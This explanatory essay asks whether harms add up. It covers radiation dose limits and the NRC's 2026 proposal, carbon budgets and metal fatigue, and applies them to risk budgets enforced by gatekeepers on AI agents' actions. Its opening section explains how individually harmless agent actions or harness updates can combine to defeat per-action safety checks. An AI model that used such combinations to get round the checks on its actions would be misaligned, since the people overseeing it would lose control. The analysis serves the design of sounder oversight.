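# Do harms add up? The additivity assumption behind cumulative budgets, from radiation and metal fatigue to AI actions

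## What does a cumulative budget take for granted?

A cumulative budget limits the running total of some quantity. Each exposure or action uses up part of the budget, and when none is left, the exposures or actions have to stop. Radiation protection, mechanical engineering and climate policy all rely on such totals. Researchers have begun to propose cumulative budgets for AI agents, which are AI systems that run code, send messages or move money as well as produce text.

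Suppose that a gatekeeper, which approves or blocks each proposed AI action before it takes effect, allows any action whose chance of causing serious harm is one in ten thousand or less. Each approval looks reasonable by itself, but a busy agent takes thousands of actions, and 10,000 actions at the maximum allowed risk will cause one serious harm on average. The natural fix is to limit the total risk as well. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), for example, describes a gate that prices every action in advance and runs it only if the remaining reserve can cover the price. Such a limit makes sense only if the total predicts the harm, or at least never underestimates it.

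Three older sums show what that condition involves. The first, used in radiation protection, adds up doses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits a worker to a total dose of 5 rem a year. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the agency plans to keep that limit in its current overhaul, with an exception for some workers in special circumstances. The usual justification for adding doses is the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, in which cancer risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero.

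Fatigue is the damage that repeated loads do to metal, even when no single load could break it. If a part lasts 100,000 cycles at a given load, then 25,000 cycles use up a quarter of its life. To calculate Miner's sum, engineers add these fractions across all the loads, and they expect failure when the total reaches 1.

Climate scientists add up tonnes of carbon dioxide. MacDougall (2017) explains in *The oceanic origin of path-independent carbon budgets* that warming is close to proportional to total emissions in nearly all Earth system models. This relationship, called the transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions (TCRE), yields a carbon budget, which is a finite amount of carbon that people can burn while staying below a chosen temperature.

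### Additivity, proportionality and path independence

Three properties tend to appear together in discussions of such totals. *Additivity* means the harm of several exposures together equals the sum of the harms each would do alone. *Proportionality* means harm rises in a straight line with the total, so each unit adds the same amount of harm. *Path independence* means only the total matters, not the order, timing or rate of the exposures.

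A harm that is proportional to the total dose has all three properties, which makes them easy to confuse. They separate if harm grows with the square of the total, so that a total of D does harm D². A dose of 5 then does harm 25, but two doses of 5 do harm 100 together, twice the 50 that additivity predicts. Proportionality fails too. The first unit of dose adds 1 to the harm and the tenth adds 19, so no single figure for harm per unit fits them all. A budget still works, because setting the limit at 10 keeps harm at or below 100 however the doses are scheduled.

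A budget therefore needs path independence, together with harm that does not fall as the total grows. It does not need a straight line.

Additivity and proportionality are harder to separate. If harm depends only on the total, and adds up however one splits that total, then it must satisfy h(x + y) = h(x) + h(y). The only continuous solutions are straight lines through zero. *Why λ-additive (fuzzy) measures?* (Chiţescu, 2015) applies this classical result to the general theory of quantities that may or may not add. Harm can still be additive without being proportional to the total if the total counts the wrong thing. For example, the harm from deleting ten unrelated files may be exactly the sum of the harms from deleting each one, yet bear no fixed relation to the number of files.

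Path independence can also hold under only some conditions. Seshadri (2020), in *Cumulative emissions accounting of greenhouse gases due to path independence*, points out that cumulative accounting needs only this property, whatever the shape of the curve, and then works out when a greenhouse gas has it. Warming depends on both the total amount of the gas people have emitted and the share still in the air, which falls as the gas decays. The total is a good guide to warming only if it changes much faster than the share does. For a gas with a single atmospheric lifetime, this is roughly true when emissions rise and fall within a period comparable to that lifetime or shorter.

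Seshadri's example is HFC-143a, one of the industrial gases that replaced ozone-depleting substances. It has a lifetime of about 52 years, and its emissions began to grow in the 1990s. In a simple climate model, scenarios that cut emissions nearly to zero by the middle of this century all produce roughly the same warming for a given total of emissions. With slower cuts, the same total produces different amounts of warming in different scenarios. Even with fast cuts, this relationship holds only while emissions continue. Once they stop, the gas decays and its warming shrinks, but total emissions to date stay the same. Whether a budget for HFC-143a is sound therefore depends on the likely path of emissions as well as on the chemistry.

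### The smallest failure

Let H be the harm that a set of actions does. Action A copies a customer database into a folder that only staff can open. Action B opens that folder, until then empty, to the public. Either action alone is harmless; together they leak the database. In symbols:

H(A) = 0, H(B) = 0, H(A and B) = 1.

If the gatekeeper counts only the harm each action would do alone, the running total is still zero when the leak happens. Lowering the limit does not help, because neither action adds to the total.

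Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal version of this case, in which two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately can reach it by pooling what they have. Spera, who works at a company with a provisional patent on the method, calls the counterexample intentionally minimal and acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. In the paper's sample of 900 records of multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one step that required several earlier results at once. These are ordinary dependencies, such as an itinerary that needs both a flight and a hotel, so the figure shows that joint effects are common in agents' work but not how often they are harmful.

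Checking pairs of actions would catch the database leak, but some failures need three parts. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) examines updates to an agent's harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. For each group of three updates, the experiments covered all eight combinations, from no updates to all three. A case counted as a three-way failure only if the full set produced a safety violation while the other seven combinations remained safe and useful. Such failures occurred on two agent test suites, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. These are software updates rather than actions, but the arithmetic is the same, because the harm is zero for each update and each pair but not for all three together.

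### Thresholds, order and interaction

A *threshold* is a level below which an exposure does no harm, or above which harm jumps. Its effect on a budget depends on whether it applies to the total dose or to the dose in a given period. Suppose that a poison does nothing until the total in the body passes 10 units. Two doses of 6 are each harmless alone but do harm together. Adding their separate harms gives zero, but adding the doses gives 12, so a limit of 10 on the total dose works exactly. Now suppose that the body can clear up to 5 units a day without injury. Twenty daily doses of 1 do nothing, while a single dose of 20 does harm. The totals are equal, so no limit on total dose can separate the two cases.

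The doses of 6 also show why it matters whether one adds up causes or harms. The US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR) makes this distinction in its framework for chemical mixtures. *Dose additivity* sums the exposures, weighted for potency, and estimates the effect from the total. *Response additivity* sums the probabilities of harm from each component, assuming the components act independently. The two rules can give different predictions for the same mixture.

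*Synergy* means that joint harm is greater than a stated no-interaction rule predicts, and *antagonism* means that it is smaller. Whether harms count as interacting therefore depends on the rule. The two doses of 6 look synergistic under response additivity, because neither has an effect alone but together they do. Under dose additivity, they don't interact. ATSDR warns that many claims of synergy in the early toxicology literature rest on a weak design, in which researchers combined two doses below their thresholds, saw a response, and declared an interaction that dose addition alone might have explained. An example of antagonism in AI actions is two messages that leak the same secret to the same person. Each would do harm 1 alone, and together they still do harm 1.

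A *sequence effect* occurs when the same exposures do different harm in a different order. Berenblum and Haran (1955) tested for one in *The Significance of the Sequence of Initiating and Promoting Actions*. They reasoned that if two treatments merely added up, their order should not matter. They painted the skin of 22 mice once with a carcinogen and then 40 times with croton oil, a substance that promotes tumours, and gave another 20 mice the same treatments in reverse order. Benign tumours developed in 11 of the 22 mice that received the carcinogen first and in 2 of the 20 that received it last. One of those two had a tumour before it received the carcinogen.

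The result does not hold for every pair of chemicals. Iversen and Iversen (1982), in *Must initiators come first?*, gave mice four applications of a different carcinogen and four of a different promoter, and found no significant difference in tumours between the two orders. They accepted the objection that their carcinogen dose was strong enough to cause tumours without a promoter, whereas Berenblum and Haran's single application was not meant to do so. Order may therefore matter at one dose and not at another. Where it matters, H has to describe sequences of actions, since a set has no order. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on AI openness and safety, gives drug synthesis as a possible case for AI agents, in which the individual steps may be innocuous but a specific sequence of them leads to illegal activity.

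Radiation and carbon budgets add up amounts of a cause, such as a radiation dose or tonnes of carbon, which instruments and fuel records can supply before anyone knows what harm will follow. Scientists can later revise their estimate of the harm a given total does without changing the recorded amounts. An email and a bank transfer have no such unit in common, so proposals for AI agents tend to add estimates of the harm or risk itself. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), for example, uses a "safety cost" that accumulates over an agent's workflow. Any interaction missing from those estimates will also be missing from the total.

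### Three claims a budget can make

Which assumptions a budget needs depends on what it is for. Billing a company for the harm its agent does requires the sum to *equal* the harm. Choosing the safer of two ways to do a job only requires the sum to *rank* options correctly, so that a larger total always means more harm. A safety limit requires the sum to be an *upper bound*, so that the harm never exceeds the total.

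If the sum of the separate harms equals the true harm, it also ranks situations correctly and gives an upper bound on harm. But either of those two properties can hold without the other. When harm is the square of the dose, total dose ranks every situation correctly, but two doses of 5 have separate harms that add up to 50 and a true harm of 100, so the sum is not an upper bound. In the duplicated leak, the separate harms add up to 2 and the true harm is 1, so the sum is a safe upper bound. However, it ranks the duplicated leak as worse than a single leak of a different secret that does harm 1.5.

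The database example defeats all three claims at once, as long as the charges are the separate harms. Could a better rule for combining them repair it? One well-known candidate, the λ-rule that Chiţescu studies, adds an interaction term to the sum:

H(A and B) = H(A) + H(B) + λ·H(A)·H(B).

A positive λ represents synergy and a negative λ antagonism. But if both separate harms are zero, the extra term is zero for any λ, so the pair's harm is zero too. Chiţescu's analysis extends this result to any score that adds up across actions and converts into harm through a continuous, strictly rising curve that starts at zero. If A and B do no harm, their scores are zero, so the pair's score and harm are also zero.

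This argument does not apply to a curve with a flat stretch. Suppose A and B each count as one half, harm begins only at a total of 1, and the total must stay below 1. The budget then allows either action alone but not both.

That repair works for two actions but can fail with four. Suppose that an agent can publish the first or second half of either of two passwords. Two halves of the same password expose an account, but halves of different passwords are useless together. To block both matching pairs, the charges in each must reach the limit, so the four charges must total at least twice the limit. The two mismatched pairs, each combining the first half of one password with the second half of the other, contain the same four charges. At least one of those pairs must therefore also reach the limit, and the budget blocks it although it does no harm. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot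 Be Verified* (2026) uses the same arrangement of matched and mismatched pairs, with agents in place of passwords, to prove that no list of individually approved agents can separate the safe pairs from the unsafe ones. A sum can still be an upper bound on harm in such cases if the charges are high enough, but the budget then forbids some harmless combinations.

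## Does radiation risk add up dose by dose?

The linear no-threshold model assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, so a person's total dose determines their added risk. Dose is usually measured in sieverts (Sv), a unit of absorbed energy weighted by the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. Suppose each sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying from cancer. A dose of 10 millisieverts (mSv) then adds 0.05 points. Ten such doses add 0.5 points, the same as a single dose of 100 mSv.

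The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses this figure of 5 percentage points per sievert and calculates lifetime risks in the same way. In its proposed rule of July 2026, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the NRC considers someone who receives 1 mSv, the annual limit for the public, every year for 70 years. The total of 70 mSv adds 0.35 percentage points to a lifetime fatal cancer risk of about 20%.

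A dose in sieverts is itself a weighted sum of the doses to different organs. Scientists have revised the weights several times. But the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose recommendations underlie the NRC's rules, advises regulators to add doses calculated with the old and new weights without correcting the old doses.

### Cancer and tissue damage

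The NRC's current rules date from 1991 and rest on three assumptions. First, at the doses radiation workers usually receive, the probability of cancer or genetic damage rises in a straight line with dose, without a threshold. Second, the severity of a cancer does not depend on the dose that caused it. Third, other injuries have thresholds, so employers can prevent them by keeping doses below those levels. Specialists call cancer and genetic damage *stochastic effects*, because they occur by chance, and the injuries with thresholds *tissue effects*.

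Each added dose of radiation raises the probability of getting cancer, rather than the cancer's severity. A person who receives 100 mSv is ten times as likely to get cancer from the radiation as a person who receives 10 mSv. The NRC adopted this assumption as a matter of policy. It acknowledged in 1991 that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer at all, or whether the risk at such doses is proportional to the dose.

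It is less clear whether doses should be added up for tissue effects, such as damage to the lens of the eye. The ICRP puts the threshold for lens damage at about 0.5 gray (Gy). The gray measures absorbed energy without the sievert's weights, but the two units are nearly interchangeable for X-rays and gamma rays. The NRC allows workers 0.15 Sv to the lens each year and points out that this is less than half the threshold, but a worker who received the full amount every year would pass 0.5 Gy in the fourth year. The NRC's comparison is reassuring only if the lens recovers between years, so that the threshold applies to each year's dose and not to the total.

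A US advisory council has recommended cutting the annual dose limit for the lens of the eye to 0.05 Sv. The NRC considers the evidence preliminary and proposes no cut. Some research suggests that cataracts are stochastic, and the NRC now plans to stop listing them as an example of a tissue effect.

### One large dose or ten small ones

A straight line is not the only simple curve that researchers fit to cancer data. In the linear-quadratic model, the risk from a dose D received all at once is

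risk = aD + bD².

The usual explanation is that a single radiation track through a cell can do lasting damage by itself, which gives the first term, aD. Two tracks close together in time can also do damage that neither would do alone, which gives the second, bD². If a person receives several doses far enough apart for cells to finish repairs in between, each dose adds its own aD + bD² to the total.

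If b/a is 0.5 per Sv and risk is measured in units where a is 1, a single dose of 1 Sv carries a risk of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Ten well-separated doses of 0.1 Sv carry a total risk of 10 × (0.1 + 0.005) = 1.05, so the single dose is 43% riskier. Splitting a dose D into n equal, well-separated parts gives a risk of aD + bD²/n, so the squared term almost disappears when n is large.

In this model, the schedule of doses therefore affects the risk, so path independence fails. A budget can still work if it also limits each dose. If no single dose exceeds d, the risk from a total dose D cannot exceed (a + bd)D. Suppose the ratio of b to a is the same as before and no dose exceeds 50 mSv, the annual limit for US workers. The squared term then adds at most 2.5% to the linear one, so the total dose predicts the risk closely.

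The curve is a bigger problem when researchers use risks measured at large, sudden doses to estimate the risk of small ones. In the example, a straight line from zero to the risk at 1 Sv has a slope of 1.5, but the true slope at very small doses is 1, so the line overstates their risk by half. To correct for this, scientists divide the high-dose slope by a *dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor* (DDREF), which would be 1.5 here. The risks of small doses still add up after the correction, because it lowers the slope equally for all of them. The NRC says the right value of the factor is uncertain and a matter of scientific judgement.

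### Survivors and workers

The main source of risk estimates is the Life Span Study, which has followed about 120,000 people from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, most of them atomic bomb survivors, since 1950. The harm took years to appear. According to *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors* (2025), the study's first report, in 1962, confirmed extra deaths from leukaemia but found no other effect on death rates. Reports in 1964 and 1965 found extra deaths from solid cancers (cancers other than those of the blood) among heavily exposed survivors.

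In a passage that the NRC quotes, the ICRP says that the risk of solid cancer among survivors is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays (mGy). Below that level, ordinary variation in cancer rates and small biases increasingly hide any effect. For example, if 10,000 people each receive 10 mSv, the linear model predicts 5 extra cancer deaths. About 2,000 of the 10,000 would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 40.

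The survivor study compares people who received different single doses, because each survivor's exposure was nearly instantaneous. It can show that twice the dose brings twice the risk. Even at high doses, though, it can't show that two doses a year apart do as much harm as both at once.

Nuclear workers come closer to filling that gap, because their doses build up over a career. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) combines records from France, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) covers 309,932 workers whose employers had monitored their radiation exposure with personal badges. Of the 103,553 who had died, 28,089 died of solid cancers.

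The researchers modelled each worker's death rate as

rate = baseline × (1 + βZ),

where Z is the worker's cumulative dose up to ten years earlier, to allow time for a cancer to develop and kill. The baseline varied with country, age, sex, year of birth, socioeconomic status and other characteristics. They estimated β at 0.52 per Gy, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.77. A worker with a total of 100 mGy would thus have a death rate from solid cancer about 5% higher than a similar worker with no dose. The average total was only 17.7 mGy, which corresponds to an increase of about 0.9%.

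The equation assumes that only the total dose matters, apart from the ten-year delay. The good fit of a straight line therefore supports adding doses but does not directly compare different schedules. *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* (2024) recounts an earlier INWORKS analysis of timing, which found hints that the risk per unit of dose varied with time for several cancers. The variation was statistically significant only for chronic myeloid leukaemia, where the risk depended on the time since exposure.

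When Richardson and colleagues included only cumulative doses from 0 to 100 mGy, the estimated risk per gray was roughly double the full-range estimate, with a wider confidence interval. Across the full range, a curve that flattened at higher doses fitted slightly better than a straight line, but the evidence was weak (P = 0.11 for one version and 0.08 for another). Such a curve is the opposite of the linear-quadratic pattern, in which risk per unit grows with dose. If the flattening is real, a budget based on a linear fit to the full range counts too little risk per mSv for people with small totals, even though the linear model has a reputation for being cautious.

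There are other explanations for the flattening. *INWORKS2* (2026), a UK government summary, notes that dose measurements for early workers were probably much less reliable. Also, only workers who stayed healthy enough to keep their jobs could build up large total doses, which could make high doses look safer than they are. The risk per unit of dose was close to the low-dose result for workers hired later, but much lower for those hired earlier. The flattening also disappeared when researchers left out lung cancer. The summary concludes that abandoning the straight line would be premature.

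Richardson and colleagues did not add neutron doses, or doses from tritium inside the body, to the badge readings, so the totals were incomplete. *INWORKS2* also describes a UK analysis in which cancer rose in a straight line with recorded dose among workers monitored only for external radiation, but showed no relationship with recorded dose among workers also monitored for internal contamination. A budget can fail in the same way if its records are incomplete, even when the harms add up.

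Estimates from other groups of workers vary. In *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018) followed 167,003 UK workers for an average of 32 years and found an increase of 0.28 per Sv in deaths from cancers other than leukaemia. A study of 407,391 workers in 15 countries found 0.97 per Sv for all cancers, but *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea* reports that the result was no longer statistically significant once researchers removed Canadian data with uncertain doses. The evidence that risk rises with cumulative dose is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular rate of increase.

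These slopes matter for the dose-rate correction because workers should show a lower slope than bomb survivors if doses spread over years do much less harm per unit than a sudden dose. In BMJ Group's *Findings should inform rules on workplace protection from low-dose radiation, say researchers* (2023), the INWORKS researchers say they found no evidence of such a reduction for solid cancers. The confidence interval is wide enough that a modest reduction remains possible.

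### Repair, thresholds and hormesis

One biological argument against a straight line is that cells can repair damaged DNA, and badly damaged cells can destroy themselves before they become cancerous. Cells may also show an *adaptive response*, in which a small dose makes them better able to withstand a later one. That would be a sequence effect, since a small dose followed by a large one would do less harm than the same doses in reverse order. The NRC accepts that these mechanisms complicate extrapolation from high doses.

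But effective repair does not by itself produce a threshold. If cells correctly repair 99% of the damage at every low dose, the remaining 1% is still proportional to dose. NRC staff argued in 2012 that a threshold could exist only if repair were totally effective at low doses or if a single track of radiation could do no harm. They thought both unlikely because cancers can bypass the body's efficient defences.

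Defenders of the linear model can also point out that any dose adds to existing damage, since everyone receives natural background radiation and cells suffer damage from many other causes. Let h be cancer risk as a function of total damage, B the damage already present, and d the damage from a small extra dose. The added risk is h(B + d) − h(B), which for a smooth curve is approximately d times the slope of h at B. Small doses then have nearly proportional effects even if the whole curve is far from straight. The argument requires radiation to contribute to the same process that already causes cancer, and the approximation gives no added risk if the slope at B is zero.

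Some critics think the threshold applies to the dose rate. In *Strength of Association*, Hargraves argues that cells keep up with repairs as long as the dose stays below about 20 mSv a day, so the cumulative dose hardly matters. He recommends a limit of 2 mSv a day, which would allow 730 mSv a year. If he is right, the total is the wrong thing to limit, as it was for the poison the body clears daily.

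INWORKS is evidence against this view. Its workers' career totals averaged less than 20 mSv, so few can have come near that dose in a day, yet their risk rose with the total. Hargraves replies that he sees no increase in plots of worker data below 50 mSv. But a trend can be too slight to see in a plot and still be detectable statistically, and *INWORKS2* reports that the slope remained statistically significant when researchers included only totals up to 50 mGy. Confounding is a more serious objection. For example, the study could not directly rule out differences in smoking, although the increase persisted when researchers excluded lung cancer.

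The NRC cites a 2020 review which concluded that any total-dose threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv. That is a fifth of the annual limit for US workers, so even if a threshold exists, it would not make doses near the limit harmless.

*Hormesis* is the stronger claim that low doses are beneficial. If it were true, the first doses in a budget would reduce harm, and a lower total would not always be safer. Supporters point to regions with high natural radiation and low cancer rates. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* explains that many of these places are at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. It also describes Misasa, a Japanese spa town known for its radon, a radioactive gas, where an early study found unusually low death rates from lung cancer. Six years later, researchers compared residents by the radon levels in their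 homes and found no difference in cancer deaths.

In 2015, three petitions asked the NRC to abandon the linear model, largely on grounds of hormesis. Among other changes, they asked it to double the worker limit to 100 mSv a year, raise the public limit to the same level and end the lower limits for children and pregnant women. The NRC rejected the petitions in 2021, saying it had found no compelling evidence for hormesis and that no authoritative scientific advisory body supported it as a basis for regulation.

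### Adding doses across many people

The linear model also lets us add doses across people. The total, called the *collective dose*, is measured in person-sieverts. One million people who each receive 1 mSv have a collective dose of 1,000 person-sieverts, and so do 10,000 people who each receive 100 mSv. If each sievert raises a person's risk of death by 5 percentage points, the model predicts 50 deaths in either group.

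The prediction for 100 mSv deserves more confidence than the one for 1 mSv. The survivor data are informative down to about 100 mSv, and 1 mSv is a hundred times lower. Any error in the slope at very low doses applies to all one million people, so a larger population increases the predicted number of deaths without making the prediction more reliable. In its 2007 recommendations, the ICRP accepts collective dose as a tool for comparing protective measures but advises against using it to calculate cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations.

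The NRC uses collective dose to compare protective measures, a use the ICRP accepts. It values each person-rem of dose avoided (0.01 person-sieverts) at $5,200 in 2014 dollars, which it gets by multiplying the value society places on preventing a death by the cancer risk per unit of dose. A shield that spares one worker 10 mSv is therefore worth as much as one that spares 1,000 workers 0.01 mSv each. If the linear model overstates the risk of tiny doses, the money spent on the second shield is wasted, but nobody has predicted deaths that may not occur.

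### The dispute over US rules

On 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reconsider the linear model and the rule based on it. That rule requires companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the legal limits. The order claimed that the model and the rule "lack sound scientific basis" and objected that they require nuclear plants to guard against radiation below natural levels (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). It directed the NRC to consider fixed limits instead.

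The NRC accepted only part of this criticism in the proposal it announced on 1 July 2026. It found no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer, so it rejected a system that would treat any dose below a fixed limit as safe. It kept the linear model because it could find no agreed alternative ready for regulatory use. But it proposed removing ALARA, which it said had turned into pressure to reduce doses without a reasonable stopping point.

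The NRC would replace ALARA with requirements for more precautions as expected doses rise. Workers would still need training above 1 mSv a year and individual monitoring above 5 mSv. Companies could decline further protection if it cost more than $5,200 per person-rem avoided. They could skip this analysis for members of the public when projected doses were below 0.25 mSv a year. Doses below that cut-off would in effect be counted as harmless, although the NRC does not claim that there is a threshold below which radiation does no harm.

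Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, agrees with the NRC about the science but opposes the change. He told Reuters that it would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money (*US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*, The Daily Record, 2026). His objection follows from proportionality. If every unit of dose does the same harm, a dose just below the limit is almost as bad as one just above it. The limit alone gives a company no reason to reduce doses already below it, whereas ALARA did.

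The industry expects doses to stay low anyway. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, says in KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) that companies will not "let everything run up to the limits". The NRC adds that work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive, which gives companies their own reason to reduce exposure.

One part of the proposal would raise the level of radioactive emissions that triggers reporting and a review of corrective measures, from a public dose of 0.1 mSv a year to 0.25 mSv. The NRC uses the linear model to defend this change. It calculates that the extra risk of fatal cancer over 70 years would rise from about 0.035 to 0.09 percentage points, which is still tiny compared with the ordinary risk of 20%. A critic can use the same calculation to object that the permitted risk would more than double. Better data on low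 doses would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how much risk is acceptable and how much is worth spending to reduce it.

The worker limit resets every year, but the modelled risk accumulates. Someone who received the full 50 mSv every year for 40 years would accumulate 2 Sv and about 10 percentage points of extra risk. Around 1990, the ICRP recommended an average of no more than 20 mSv a year over five years, which would reduce the 40-year total to 0.8 Sv, but the NRC declined to adopt it. The new proposal would let some workers exceed the annual limit if they stayed within a limit covering several years. That exception makes sense only if the total dose matters more than when workers receive it.

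The public had until 31 August 2026 to comment on the proposed radiation rule, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). The NRC appears not to have issued a final version by late November. It did issue a final rule on a different subject under the same executive order on 3 November, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

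## Does metal fatigue add up cycle by cycle?

Engineers can test additivity more directly than radiation scientists can, because they can load metal until it breaks. Fatigue usually begins at a small flaw, such as the edge of a weld. Repeated loading turns the flaw into a crack, and each further cycle lengthens it slightly until the remaining metal cannot carry the load.

Laboratories measure fatigue life by applying stress cycles of constant size to identical specimens and counting how many cycles each one survives. Plotting the number of cycles to failure, N, at each stress level, S, gives an *S-N curve*. For many welded steel joints, N is inversely proportional to the cube of the stress range, which is the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle. Doubling the range therefore cuts the life to an eighth.

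Loads on real structures vary, so engineers use Miner's sum to combine the fractions of life used at different stress levels. With n cycles at a level where the part would last N, the sum is

n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + n₃/N₃ + …

Miner's rule adds up the fraction of fatigue life used at each stress level and predicts failure when the sum reaches 1. Toxicologists use a formula of the same form to add doses of different chemicals. *Mean stress effect on Gaßner curves interpreted as shifted Wöhler curves* (2019) traces Miner's rule to Palmgren, who proposed it for ball bearings in 1924 without deriving it. Miner published the first derivation in 1945.

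Suppose a bracket lasts 10,000 cycles at high stress, 100,000 at medium stress and 1,000,000 at low stress. Under the rule, one high-stress cycle then does as much damage as 100 low-stress ones. Each year the bracket undergoes 1,000 high-stress cycles, 20,000 medium-stress ones and 100,000 low-stress ones. These use up 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4 of its life, so the rule predicts that it will break after two and a half years.

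These fractions measure life used up rather than harm, since a bracket whose fractions add up to 0.9 still works. As long as the order of the loads does not matter, they can share a budget, as can doses of the poison that does nothing until its total in the body passes a threshold.

Even seemingly identical specimens break after different numbers of cycles because each has its own hidden flaws, so an S-N curve has to specify a probability of failure. In *Probabilistic formulation of Miner's rule and application to structural fatigue*, Cartiaux, Ehrlacher and colleagues (2023) work out what the sum then means. If engineers use the curve for 5% failures, 5% of parts have failed when the sum reaches 1. With the spread of lives in their numerical example, 1.8% of parts have failed at a sum of 0.5 and 13.5% at 2, and half survive until the sum reaches about 5.7.

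### Why uneven damage can still add up

Miner's rule can still hold even though real cracks tend to speed up as they grow, and the rule seems to require every cycle at a given stress to lengthen the crack by the same amount.

Suppose a crack doubles in length every 1,000 cycles under a high load and every 10,000 under a low one, and the part breaks when the crack has grown from 1 mm to 16 mm. That takes four doublings, so the part lasts 4,000 high-load cycles or 40,000 low-load cycles. After 2,000 high-load cycles, the crack is 4 mm long. It has completed only a fifth of its growth, but half of the part's life is gone. The remaining two doublings take 20,000 low-load cycles, half of the part's life at that load. The two fractions of life add up to 1, whichever load comes first.

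The general argument is short. Let D be the damage, and suppose that its growth per cycle is the product of one function of the damage and another of the stress:

dD/dn = g(D) × h(S).

Dividing by g(D) and integrating from the initial damage to failure gives

∫ dD/g(D) = h(S₁)n₁ + h(S₂)n₂ + …

The left-hand side is the same for every loading history, so call it K. If the part stays at stress S₁ throughout, it fails after N₁ = K/h(S₁) cycles, and likewise for the other levels. Replacing each h(S) with K/N and dividing by K gives

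1 = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

The order of the loads does not matter as long as the ratio of the damage from a high-load cycle to the damage from a low-load cycle stays the same throughout the part's life.

Todinov (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient condition for additivity*, shows that the converse also holds, so Miner's rule can predict fatigue life if and only if the growth rate of damage splits into such a product. In a later paper, *Improving reliability and reducing risk by minimizing the rate of damage accumulation*, Todinov applies this test to two laws of crack growth. The widely used Paris law passes because its growth rate is proportional to a power of the stress range times a function of crack length. A law for very small cracks fails because it subtracts a constant from the growth rate.

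A simplified version shows why the subtraction matters. In it, a crack of length a, in suitable units, grows by 2a − 1 per cycle under a high load and by a − 1 under a low one. When a is 1, the high load lengthens the crack by 1 and the low load does nothing. When a is 2, the crack grows by 3 under the high load and by 1 under the low one. Because no fixed number of low cycles equals one high cycle, no fixed damage value per cycle for each load can be right throughout the part's life.

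In the NASA report *Re-examination of Cumulative Fatigue Damage Analysis*, Manson and Halford express the condition using a graph of damage against the fraction of life used. Life fractions add up if the curves for all stress levels coincide, even if the shared curve is not straight, but not if the curves differ in shape.

### High loads first or low loads first

A formula by Marco and Starkey makes the consequences of differently shaped curves easy to calculate.

 

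The formula gives the damage after n cycles as

D = (n/N)^x,

where the exponent x can depend on the stress. Let x be 1 at high stress and 3 at low stress, so that damage grows steadily under high cycles but starts slowly and then accelerates under low ones.

If the part spends half of its life at high stress first, the damage is 0.5. Low-stress cycles alone would have taken 0.5^(1/3) = 0.79 of the low-stress life to do that much damage, so the part has only 0.21 of that life left and fails at a sum of 0.5 + 0.21 = 0.71. If the low-stress cycles come first, half of the low-stress life produces damage of only 0.5³ = 0.125, so the part has 0.875 of its high-stress life left and fails at a sum of 0.5 + 0.875 = 1.375. Calderon-Uriszar-Aldaca and Biezma (2017) point out in *A plain linear rule for fatigue analysis under natural loading* that the order effect disappears if the exponent is the same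 at every stress, even if damage is far from linear.

Thoroughly mixing high and low loads does not average these errors out. If short blocks of high and low cycles alternate, each using the same small fraction of life, the part in this example fails at a sum of about 0.79. The high cycles advance the damage quickly in the early stage, when low cycles do little, and the low cycles advance it quickly in the late stage.

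Manson and Halford calculate a similar case with a method based on their two-level tests. They divide fatigue life into two phases and apply a separate linear sum to each. In their example, each repeated block consists of 10 cycles at a load that would cause failure in 1,000 cycles and 1,000 cycles at a load that would cause failure in 100,000. By Miner's rule, each block uses up 2% of the part's life, so the part should fail after 50 blocks. Their method predicts failure after 26.4 blocks, at a Miner's sum of only 0.53.

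### Sums at failure in tests

Laboratory results vary widely. Meggiolaro and colleagues (2017) report that Miner gave 0.7 to 2.2 as typical sums at failure, while a textbook by Juvinall gives a range of 0.18 to 23 for tests that apply all the large loads before the small ones or the reverse. Loads in service rarely follow such ordered sequences, which is one reason engineers tolerate the rule.

But irregular loading is not always safer. *Cumulative Damage and Life Prediction Models for High-Cycle Fatigue of Metals* (2021), a review, describes a survey of test programmes by Schütz in which Miner's rule tended to underestimate life when low loads came first and overestimate it when high loads came first. Under random loads, overestimates by a factor of ten or more were not uncommon. By contrast, eFatigue's *Damage Summation Technical Background*, a guide from a fatigue-software site, puts the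 damage sum at failure under random loading at about 1.

Some of these errors come from using the wrong value of N rather than from adding the fractions. In *Investigation of Fatigue Damage to Welded Joints under Variable Amplitude Loading Spectra*, Zhang and Maddox (2009) reanalysed one set of earlier tests in which welded joints had failed at sums of 0.49 to 0.74. The original analysis had used an S-N curve from specimens under lower average tension. With a curve measured under high tension, the sums rose to between 0.75 and 0.95.

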